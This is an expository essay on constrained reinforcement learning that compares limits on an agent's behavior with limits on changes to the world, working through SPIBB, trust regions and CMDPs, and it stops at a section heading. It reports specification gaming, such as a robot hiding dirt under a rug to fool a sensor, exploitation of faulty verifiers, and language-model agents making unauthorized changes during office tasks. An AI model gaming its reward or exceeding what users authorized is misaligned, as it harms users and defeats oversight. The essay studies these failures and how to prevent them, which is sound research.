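# Limiting behavior or limiting the world state: two kinds of conservatism in constrained reinforcement learning

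## What does it mean to keep an optimizer close to what is known to be safe?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error to maximize a score called the reward. People write the reward by hand or train it from human judgments, and either way it tends to capture only part of what they want. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on how the agent can pursue it. Some limits keep the agent's behavior close to behavior that people already accept, while others keep the state of the world close to some reference state. Both kinds give up some reward to stay close to what is familiar.

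*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since going around takes longer and breaking the vase carries no penalty. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible.

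Suppose the robot already has a slow routine for crossing the room, which people have watched for months without complaint. One fix is to let the robot look for more reward while keeping its choices close to that routine. Another is to have it leave the rest of the room roughly as it was, so the box may move but the vase, the socket and the walls should stay as they are. The second fix doesn't require a trusted routine, but unlike the first, it requires an inventory of the room or at least some way to measure change.

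Software agents now show the same fault in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. It compared every change the models made with those the user had authorized. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model errs if it also comments on a linked internal ticket. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, and runs on those requests pass the goal check automatically. The 156 unambiguous tasks are a fairer comparison with the robot and the vase, and on those the models made unauthorized changes in 4.1% of successful runs. A check that looks only for the requested result misses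 all of these cases. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses checks of this kind, as it acknowledges, so an agent that also creates a second, unrequested record still passes.

### Agents, rewards and reference points

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution for the first state, and a reward function. In the example, a state records where the robot, the box and the vase are, and the actions are the robot's movements. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. When the robot is facing the vase, a policy might give probability 0.9 to going around it and 0.1 to going straight ahead.

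A policy's return is the reward it can expect over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast their weight shrinks. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return of policy π under reward R as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything that chance might bring. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of exactly 1. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 10 at the third step gives 0.1 × 0.81 × 10 = 0.81. Much of the literature leaves the factor out, and its returns are then larger by 1/(1 − γ).

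The same weights define the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. If γ = 0.9 and the robot spends its first step in the doorway and every later step inside the room, the doorway has a share of 0.1 and the room 0.9. The return is then the reward averaged over this distribution:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

This holds for every function R of states and actions, including those nobody has written down. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore score the same on all of them, which is one reason Laidlaw and colleagues penalize differences in occupancy measures instead of differences in action choices.

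The agent receives a proxy reward, R̃, and never sees the true reward, R, which would capture everything people want. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small case with a known gap between the two. A simulated robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, and the true reward counts the units of dirt delivered to a bin. The robot can also cover dirt with a rug. After training on the proxy, it scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward.

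An omitted value is something people care about that neither the proxy reward nor any written constraint includes, such as the vase before anyone thinks of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that leaving values out can do arbitrarily large harm in a model world with limited resources. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that even a proxy that responds to everything people value can be catastrophic.

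Each repair needs a baseline policy, written π₀, to measure from. This is a way of acting that people judge acceptable, like the robot's old routine, though it need not be good at the task. For a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used a common model of human driving as the baseline.

A reference state is the state of the world from which one measures change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three candidates: the starting state, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing all along, and the state that would have followed if it had skipped only its latest action. If a candle burns in the robot's room for an hour, it ends up shorter than in the starting state, but no shorter than it would be if the robot had stood still. Doing nothing can also be harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact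 Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably lead to a crash.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Keeping a new policy close to the baseline policy requires a way to measure how much the two differ. Three measures are common, and all of them can be computed for a single choice between two actions. When the agent faces the vase, the baseline policy goes around it with probability 0.9 and straight ahead with probability 0.1. The new policy takes each action with probability 0.5.

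Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ · Σ |π(a) − π₀(a)| = ½ · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here no event's probability changes by more than 0.4.

KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities, with the expectation taken under the new policy:

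KL = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

Chi-squared divergence squares each difference and divides it by the baseline probability:

χ² = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a) = 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 ≈ 1.78

The measures differ in how they treat actions that are rare under the baseline. If the baseline policy goes straight ahead with probability 0.01 and the new policy does so with probability 0.41, total variation distance is still 0.4, but KL divergence rises from 0.51 to about 1.22 and chi-squared divergence from 1.78 to about 16.2. If the baseline never goes straight ahead, KL and chi-squared divergence are infinite whenever the new policy has any chance of doing so, while total variation distance can never exceed 1.

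A cap on KL divergence also caps total variation distance, because Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. In the first example, this bound is about 0.51, and the true distance is 0.4.

These figures compare choices in a single state. Averaging them over the states that the new policy visits gives an action-distribution divergence between whole policies. Applying the same formulas directly to the two policies' occupancy measures compares which states the policies visit as well as what they do there.

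### The two templates

With these pieces, "act roughly as before" and "leave the rest roughly as it was" become two optimization problems with the same objective.

| | Behavior-space limit | State-space limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | J(π, R̃) | J(π, R̃) |
| Subject to | D(π, π₀) ≤ ε | distance between sₖ and refₖ ≤ δₖ, for every protected variable k |
| The designer supplies | a baseline policy π₀, a divergence D and a tolerance ε | a list of variables, with a reference value refₖ and a tolerance δₖ for each |
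| For the robot | its choices stay near the old routine | the vase moves by at most a centimeter |

The state-space condition requires |sₖ − refₖ| ≤ δₖ for each listed variable k at every step. Its strictest form sets every δₖ to zero, so nothing outside the task may change. The behavior-space condition has no list of variables, so a changed step that breaks the vase counts the same as any other changed step of the same probability. It can also rule out a harmless new route just because the old routine never took it.

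Researchers often replace either limit with a penalty. To limit changes to the world state, Krakovna and colleagues subtract β times the distance between the actual state and the reference state from the task reward. They prefer this to a hard limit because some tasks require irreversible change. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette, however large the reward. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the small gain from a shorter path does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. However, a large enough proxy reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, including one that protects something people care about a great deal.

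### Where the two limits come from

The behavior-space limit arose from a practical problem in learning. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses experience with the current policy to estimate how good each action is. A very different policy reaches other states, where those estimates may be wrong, and performance can collapse after a single bad update. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with conservative policy iteration, in which the new policy is a mixture that follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and an apparently better one with probability α. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that small steps help because similar policies lead to similar distributions of states, so value estimates made under one remain useful for the other.

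Mixtures are awkward to use with large neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantee to policies of any form by measuring the step with total variation distance or KL divergence. Its practical algorithm caps the average KL divergence of each update, and the region inside the cap is the trust region. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) wrote the general scheme as maximizing return while keeping D(π, πₖ) below a step size, where πₖ is the most recent policy, and added upper limits on the expected totals of named costs. The step-size condition has the form of the behavior-space template, except that the anchor moves with every update. These methods were meant to make reliable progress on the reward and costs that the designer had already written. Others later asked whether the same closeness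 protects anything else.

The state-space limit comes from AI-safety work on side effects, much of it prompted by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues observed that side effects may tend to be harmful because they disturb a status quo that already reflects human preferences. The amount of change is therefore a rough proxy for harm, even when nobody can say which changes matter. They considered penalizing the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state and the initial one, but rejected this "very naive" penalty because it gives an agent a reason to stop any change, including natural processes and other people's actions. The robot, for example, would have a reason to blow out the candle in its room.

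They next suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy. But a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box may drop it, so they also proposed starting from a known safe policy, even a mediocre one, and improving on it. This makes the two lines of work similar, because a trusted policy can supply the reference state. They still differ in that one compares the actions two policies choose, while the other compares the resulting states of the world.

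### A test for omitted values

Osei's cleaning robot illustrates a guarantee that is strong but narrow. Osei retrained the robot with a penalty each time it covered dirt and a further penalty if it ended the episode still carrying dirt. The final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei also proved that, in this grid, the total gain in proxy reward equals the total true reward plus the total cost. If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, the true reward is therefore at least the proxy gain minus K in every episode. The proof works because the cost counts every way dirt can vanish from the sensor's reading without reaching the bin. If a vase stood on one of the cells, the equation would still hold, but the robot could break the vase without adding to the cost. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that such constraints move the difficulty from writing the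 reward to writing the constraints.

Keeping a model close to a reference policy can limit how much its exploitation of a flaw in the training signal can change, even if no one has specified the flaw. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes training in which an automatic checker grades a model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. A KL penalty toward the reference policy limits how much the probability of exploiting the checker can change, although the penalty does not depend on which answers are correct. For the same reason, the penalty alone cannot distinguish a move toward correct answers from an equally large move toward wrong answers that the checker accepts.

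Every guarantee for either kind of limit can be tested by checking whether it still holds for a quantity that appears nowhere in the specification, which includes the proxy reward, the named costs, the protected variables and all the tolerances. Any function V of states and actions has a return J(π, V), whether or not anyone has thought of V. For example, V could equal 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. A guarantee passes if it bounds how far J(π, V) can fall below the level that the baseline policy or the reference state would have given, without anyone having to name V first.

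## What do safe policy improvement, trust regions and constrained decision processes guarantee, and about which reward?

Safe policy improvement, trust regions and constrained Markov decision processes all have safety theorems. Each theorem is about a particular reward or cost function, whose values the algorithm can read from its data or simulator. Whether the theorem protects something nobody mentioned, such as a vase, depends on that function.

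The formulas below use ρ(π), the discounted sum of the proxy reward without the factor 1 − γ, so ρ(π) = J(π, R̃)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, ρ(π) is at most 100.

### Learning from a fixed record

Trying out a new policy is sometimes too slow or too dangerous. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to show and a bad policy would stay in use all that time. The learner then has only a record of the states, actions, rewards and next states observed under the baseline policy, and must use it to produce a policy that people will use without testing it first.

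The simplest method builds a model of the environment from the frequencies in the record and computes the best policy for that model. If a robot tried an action 40 times in a given state and fell 10 times, the estimated chance of a fall is 0.25. If it tried another action once and stayed upright, the estimate is zero, and the optimizer may then choose that action every time. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that such errors also spread through learning, because the value estimate for one state builds on the estimates for the states that follow it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) notes that the method's accuracy depends on the smallest count of any state-action pair, which is almost always zero even on very small tasks.

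Safe policy improvement sets a standard that the new policy π has to meet relative to the baseline π₀:

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the loss the user will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated probability of a larger loss. Laroche and colleagues note that "safety" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, including safe exploration and the ability to interrupt an agent. They consider only safety from errors in the estimated environment.

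One way to meet the standard is to test each candidate policy on the old data before adopting it, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh did in 2015 with high-confidence policy improvement. The test weights each recorded run by the probability that the new policy would produce it, divided by the probability that the baseline would. Suppose the baseline goes around the vase with probability 0.9 and the new policy with probability 0.5. Each choice to go around then multiplies the run's weight by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each choice to go straight ahead multiplies it by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average of the recorded rewards estimates the new policy's return, and subtracting a margin for chance gives a lower bound. The user adopts the new policy only if this bound reaches the baseline's performance. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that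 uses one part of the data to pick the candidate and another to test it. Testing on the data used to pick the candidate would favor one that looked good there by luck.

This test needs no model of the environment, but the weights become unstable in long runs. In a run where the robot faces the vase ten times, the weight is 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) if it always goes straight ahead and about 0.003 if it always goes around. A few runs can then determine the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data this approach needs grows exponentially with task length.

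Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, took a different route. They estimate the transition probabilities and bound the error of each estimate, which leaves a whole set of environments that fit the data. They then look for the policy whose gain over the baseline is largest in the worst of these environments:

maximize over π the minimum over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π₀, ξ) ]

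Each comparison evaluates both policies in the same environment ξ. The usual test compares the new policy's worst return with the baseline's best return, which may come from different environments. In one of their examples, there are two possible environments. The baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second, action a₁ earns 3 and 1, and action a₂ earns 2 and 2. Always choosing a₁ improves on the baseline only in the first environment, and always choosing a₂ improves on it only in the second, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains ½ in both. The coin toss would fail the usual test because its worst return of 1.5 is below the baseline's best return of 2.

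Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so they also proposed an approximate algorithm. They call a policy safe if it performs at least as well as the baseline, and they assume the learner knows the true reward and is unsure only of the transition probabilities. This "true reward" is the function that defines ρ, so if the designer left the vase out of it, a policy that earns more by breaking the vase is safe by their definition.

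### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues found a version of the problem that a computer can solve quickly. Their method is called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, and works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data.
2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold N.
3. Estimate a model of the environment from the frequencies in the data.
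4. In each state, give every marked action exactly the probability it has under the baseline. Move all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline passes the vase on the left with probability 0.6, passes it on the right with probability 0.3, and goes straight ahead with probability 0.1, and the record has 60, 30 and 10 cases of these choices. With a threshold of 20, going straight ahead is a marked action and keeps its probability of 0.1, while the other 0.9 goes to the better of the two detours. A record ten times as long would have 100 cases of going straight ahead, so SPIBB would no longer mark that action, and the new policy would go straight ahead every time if the proxy reward favors the shortest path. The vase was safer with the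 short record only because there was too little data to estimate the proxy reward of the direct path reliably.

The SPIBB theorem has the same focus. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π₀) ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible size of a return, and ρ̂ is a return in the estimated model. The bracket is the improvement that the model predicts, and the square-root term is an allowance for errors in the model. In other words, the true improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus the allowance. Both are in units of the reward in the data. As N grows, the allowance shrinks to zero, and the guarantee becomes an exact statement about that reward and nothing else.

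However much data there is, SPIBB's new policy never takes an action in a state where the baseline never takes it, because the count for that state-action pair is zero. A robot therefore can't start walking into the vase in states where its old routine always goes around. This protection requires the baseline's probability to be exactly zero. If the baseline breaks a vase on one crossing in a thousand, a large enough dataset would allow the new policy to break one on every crossing.

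In experiments, SPIBB mostly prevented the failures it was designed to prevent. Laroche and colleagues repeated each small-scale test 100,000 times with fresh data. In a five-by-five grid where the agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time, the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The simple frequency method beat the baseline on average, but fairly often it learned a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from very large datasets, because it relied on state-action pairs with only one or two records. SPIBB's average over its worst 1% of repetitions stayed at or above the baseline, except that it fell slightly below for low thresholds and datasets of only ten runs. In randomly generated environments with 50 states and a baseline close to the best policy, SPIBB and a close variant were the only methods that counted as safe in the worst 1% of repetitions. The variant can lower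 the probability of a marked action but never raise it. It has no theorem, yet it was safer than the original in most of the experiments.

They also tested a neural network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter. An ordinary deep learning algorithm did worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in the worst tenth of its runs. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst tenth of runs with a threshold of 8 or more.

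These results are experimental evidence that SPIBB works at the thresholds tested, but the theorem can't explain them because its bound is far too loose at those thresholds. For the five-by-five grid with a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.1, the allowance for model error is about 126, while no policy can earn more than 1.

### More flexible limits and tighter bounds

SPIBB either freezes the probability of an action or lets it change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget b for each state:

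Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ b

The factor e(s, a) is the estimated error for that pair and shrinks with the square root of its count, so changes to well-documented actions use little of the budget. If the new policy is also at least as good as the baseline in every state of the estimated model, its true loss is at most bV/(1 − γ) with high probability. Nadjahi and colleagues proved another bound without this condition, but it needs an assumption that rarely holds, according to *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023). In the experiments, the soft version outscored SPIBB on average and in its worst runs.

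The soft version resembles a behavior-space limit, but it loosens as the learner gets more data. If every action in a state has the same error e, the sum is 2e times the total variation distance, so that distance can be at most b/(2e). Four times as much data halves e and therefore doubles the distance the policy can move. A tolerance for protecting the vase would not need to grow in this way, since the vase's value doesn't depend on how many records the learner has.

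Simão and colleagues showed that a learner that isn't given the baseline policy in advance can estimate it from how often each action occurs in each state of the record. This requires a larger margin ζ, and the extra margin shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs. The result matters when the baseline is human practice, as in medicine, where the record shows what doctors did but no formula exists for how they chose.

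Wienhöft and colleagues have since greatly reduced the number of samples the guarantee requires, though it is still far from practical. SPIBB's bound contains the factor 2^|S| because an action might lead to any of the |S| states. In their proof, they replace each action with a chain of two-way outcomes, in which the agent either arrives in the first state or doesn't, then, if it doesn't, either arrives in the second or doesn't, and so on. The algorithm itself stays the same. The number of samples needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The table applies their formulas to a task with four actions, γ = 0.95, returns of at most 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

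| Number of states | Samples per state-action pair, original SPIBB bound | Samples per state-action pair, two-outcome bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 million | 15 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

A further refinement lowers the two-outcome figures, but Wienhöft and colleagues report that it still needs more than 10 million samples per pair with 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice. Users therefore choose the threshold by hand and then calculate what loss the theorem would allow. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen still cite this refinement as the best known bound in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025). They reduce the data needed by pooling records that depend on the same unknown number. For example, on an icy grid where every move has the same slip probability, each move is evidence about all the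 others. They also remove actions that no optimal policy would take. Together, these steps improve data efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

All of this work makes the estimate of the measured reward more reliable. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say that SPIBB guarantees only approximate improvement over a policy that the user assumes to be safe. They add a shield, which is a filter on the available actions. The user lists the target states and the unsafe states, so a state with a broken vase counts as unsafe only if the user lists it. The user also specifies which transitions are possible. The algorithm computes a range for each transition probability from the data. It then removes any action for which, in the worst case within those ranges, the chance of reaching a target without passing through an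 unsafe state is too low. SPIBB chooses among the actions that remain. In most of their tests on four benchmarks, the shield kept the algorithm from producing unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance.

### What trust regions guarantee

Trust regions are for agents that can keep collecting experience as they learn. The theory starts from the advantage of an action, written A(s, a). This is how much more reward the agent can expect if it takes action a once in state s and then follows its current policy π, compared with following π from the start. Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma expresses the gap between any two policies in terms of these advantages:

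ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[ A(s, a) ]

where the average is over the states that the new policy π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The proof is short. If V(s) is the value of following π from state s, the advantage of an action is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Adding these terms along a run of π′, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, makes all the V terms cancel except the first. What remains is the return of π′ minus the return of π.

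The difficulty is that the agent hasn't yet visited the states to which π′ would take it. Schulman and colleagues therefore average the advantages over the states that the current policy visits, which gives an estimate L(π′) of the new policy's return. They proved that

ρ(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

where α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action choices in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The penalty contains α² because the estimate goes wrong only if two things happen. The policies must have reached different states, which takes an earlier disagreement with a chance of roughly α per step, and the new policy must then choose differently there, which has a chance of at most α. Since the gain from a good step grows with α and the penalty only with α², a small enough step in a good direction always helps.

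The penalty can be larger than any possible return, though. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is 396 for α = 0.1, while the return can't exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. For α = 0.01, the penalty falls to about 4. Maximizing the right-hand side at every update never lowers the return, but Schulman and colleagues found that the steps would be very small, so their practical algorithm uses the cap on average KL divergence instead. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced a popular successor, gives another reason for using a cap, which is that no single penalty weight works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

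These shortcuts weaken the guarantee. Achiam and colleagues proved that one update with a cap of κ on the average KL divergence can lower the return by at most

√(2κ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140, which again is more than the whole range of returns. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) concludes that Schulman and colleagues' algorithm "cannot be considered safe", although it is very efficient. The successor is looser still, because it discourages large changes by clipping the objective, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this doesn't define a formal trust region at all. In this debate, an unsafe update is one that might lower the measured reward. An update that raises the measured reward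 and breaks more vases is a success.

The performance difference lemma holds for any reward function, including one that counts intact vases. But the algorithm can use the lemma to choose an update only if it can estimate advantages under that reward function. If the specified reward leaves out something we value, the algorithm has nothing to estimate those advantages from.

### Where many small steps can lead

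A trust region moves with every update, so it does not limit how far the policy can get from the initial one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the region as a ball around the current policy, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same construction to train language models.

Suppose the robot goes straight ahead with probability 0.1 when it faces the vase, and each update raises this by 0.05. After 16 updates, the probability is 0.9. Each policy is within a total variation distance of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 0.013 of the one before it, but the last is at a total variation distance of 0.8 and a KL divergence of about 1.76 from the first. If the direct path earns more proxy reward, each update raises the proxy return, and the theorem guarantees that the exact version of the algorithm never lowers it. A fixed limit of 0.05 on the total variation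 distance from the first policy would have kept the probability at or below 0.15.

Nadjahi and colleagues point out that when the data are fixed, a limit around a fixed baseline would be too conservative for their purposes, because it ignores how much data supports each change. A limit that moves with every update is not conservative enough. Citing a 2019 result by Geist and colleagues, they note that it ends at the same policy as having no limit, which is the best policy for the estimated model. The limit changes only the intermediate policies.

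Trust regions therefore don't serve as behavior-space limits. The latest policy is the right anchor for keeping value estimates reliable, because it produced the latest data, but protecting something people already have would require a fixed anchor. Language-model training often adds a separate KL penalty toward a fixed reference model, which is a behavior-space limit.

### Putting ceilings on named costs

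A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a set of cost functions Cᵢ to the problem, each with a limit dᵢ. The agent has to maximize its return while the expected discounted total of each cost stays under its limit. When the environment is small and known, a computer can solve this exactly as a linear program, in which the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums. The variables are the entries μ(s, a) of the occupancy measure, the share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair. With the factor 1 − γ restored, the program is:

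maximize Σ μ(s, a) · R̃(s, a)

subject to

- Σ μ(s, a) · Cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every named cost i
- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · μ(s, a) for every state s′
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The middle condition ensures that the agent spends time in a state only by starting there or moving there. Dividing each μ(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy.

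For example, a robot crosses a room repeatedly, and someone puts a new vase in its way before each crossing. Going straight ahead earns a reward of 1 and breaks the vase, going around earns 0.8, and each broken vase has a cost of 1. If the average cost per crossing must be at most 0.05, the best policy is to go straight ahead on 5% of crossings, for an average reward of 0.81. The robot breaks as many vases as the limit allows because going straight earns 0.2 more than going around. A CMDP guarantees that a cost stays within its limit, but it gives the agent no reason to reduce the cost further.

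Most real problems are too large for a linear program, and many algorithms use the Lagrangian method instead. The agent maximizes R̃ − λC, where λ is the weight on cost. The algorithm raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. In the example, going straight ahead is worth 1 − λ and going around is worth 0.8, so the two are equal at λ = 0.2. The robot always breaks the vase when λ is below 0.2 and never does when λ is above it. During training, λ can oscillate around 0.2, so that the average cost approaches the limit even though many of the policies along the way exceed it. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) measures this as cost regret, the total amount by which the policies exceed their limits over all of training.

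Constrained Policy Optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, aims to respect the limits throughout training. At each update, it uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and costs of nearby policies. It then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the predicted cost limits and stay inside the trust region. The prediction can be wrong for the same reason as before, since the new policy will visit different states. They proved that the true cost of the new policy is at most

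dᵢ + √(2κ) · γεᵢ/(1 − γ)²

where εᵢ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage measured in cost i. The excess has the same form as the possible drop in reward. With the same numbers as above, it is again 140, while a cost of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 100. In simulations of walking robots, the method did enforce its constraints while training networks with thousands of parameters, so it works much better than its worst case. As with SPIBB, the experiments support it more than the theorem does.

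A CMDP can be a state-space limit, a behavior-space limit or neither, depending on its cost. The cost can be anything the designer can compute from states and actions, such as fuel or money, and it doesn't have to refer to a baseline policy. If it measures how far some variable of the world has moved, the CMDP is a state-space limit. For a behavior-space limit, suppose a baseline policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the cost is 1 whenever the agent takes a different one. The average cost is then exactly the action-distribution divergence, measured by total variation distance.

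A CMDP's state-space limit is also weaker than the template described earlier, because it applies to a discounted average, while the template requires every protected variable to stay within its tolerance at every step. Suppose the cost is 1 at every step when the vase is broken, γ is 0.9 and the limit is 0.05. A robot that leaves the vase alone for the first 29 steps and then smashes it has an average cost of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, which is within the limit. Setting the limit to zero removes this weakness, because any chance of breaking the vase at any step would then exceed the limit.

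### Naming more quantities

Designers can name more of what they care about as separate rewards. Satija and colleagues extended safe policy improvement to several rewards at once, requiring that, with probability above 1 − δ, the new policy loses less than ζ on every named reward compared with the baseline. The user also gives each reward a weight, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted sum among the policies that meet this requirement. The guarantee for each reward therefore holds even if the user gets the weights wrong. CMDPs require someone to know the right limits in advance, whereas this method sets them from the baseline's performance.

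Adding rewards widens the statistical error term only slightly, because the term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards. For the five-by-five grid discussed above, going from one reward to a thousand would widen it by at most about 13%. A longer list protects against harm under more rewards, but it can leave much less room for improvement, because a change has to avoid harm under every reward on the list. If the list contained every possible reward function and its negative, only policies with the same occupancy measure as the baseline would qualify at ζ = 0.

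Satija and colleagues tested their method on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with pits, using one reward for reaching the goal quickly and another for staying out of the pits. A run counted as a failure if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either reward. An algorithm that maximized the weighted sum of the rewards failed often, and more data didn't help, because the sum allowed it to trade one reward for the other. An algorithm that checked both rewards in the estimated model failed often with little data, but less often as the datasets grew. Their own method kept the failure rate below the chosen 10% at every dataset size, provided the limit on changing the policy wasn't too loose. Statistical safeguards therefore fix errors caused by limited data, but someone still has to specify any quantity missing from the objective.

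Satija and colleagues also applied the method to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One reward was for survival, and the other was a penalty of 10 for any treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in similar cases. When the user gave weight only to survival, an ordinary algorithm scored 97.7 on survival, compared with 64.8 for the doctors, but raised the penalty for rare treatments from 13.6 to 27.6. The safe method kept the penalty at 13.4 but scored only 66.1 on survival. With equal weights on the two rewards, the safe method scored 86.8 on survival and reduced the penalty to 2.5. The ordinary algorithm did about equally well, so the benefit in that case came from giving weight to the second reward and not from the guarantee. All these scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the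 policies aren't ready for use in hospitals.

The penalty for rare treatments is an unusual named reward because it measures how far the policy departs from what doctors usually do, rather than any particular harm. This makes it close to a behavior-space limit written as a reward. It also affected recommendations for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, although neither reward measures their use. In 722 of the model's 750 patient states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors. The ordinary algorithm trained on survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states, 295 of them with large doses. The safe method with equal weights recommended them in 93, 47 of them with large doses. The safe method's theorem covers only survival and the rarity of treatments, so a doctor who wanted a guarantee about vasopressors would have to add a third reward for them.

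## Does staying close to a baseline policy protect values nobody wrote down?

Nobody can add a reward for something they have not thought of. Limiting how far the new policy moves from a baseline policy avoids this problem, because such a limit can cover every consequence of the agent's actions. How much it protects depends on whether it applies to single steps or whole runs, which divergence it uses, and whether the baseline is the trusted policy itself or a learned copy.

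### Keeping whole runs close

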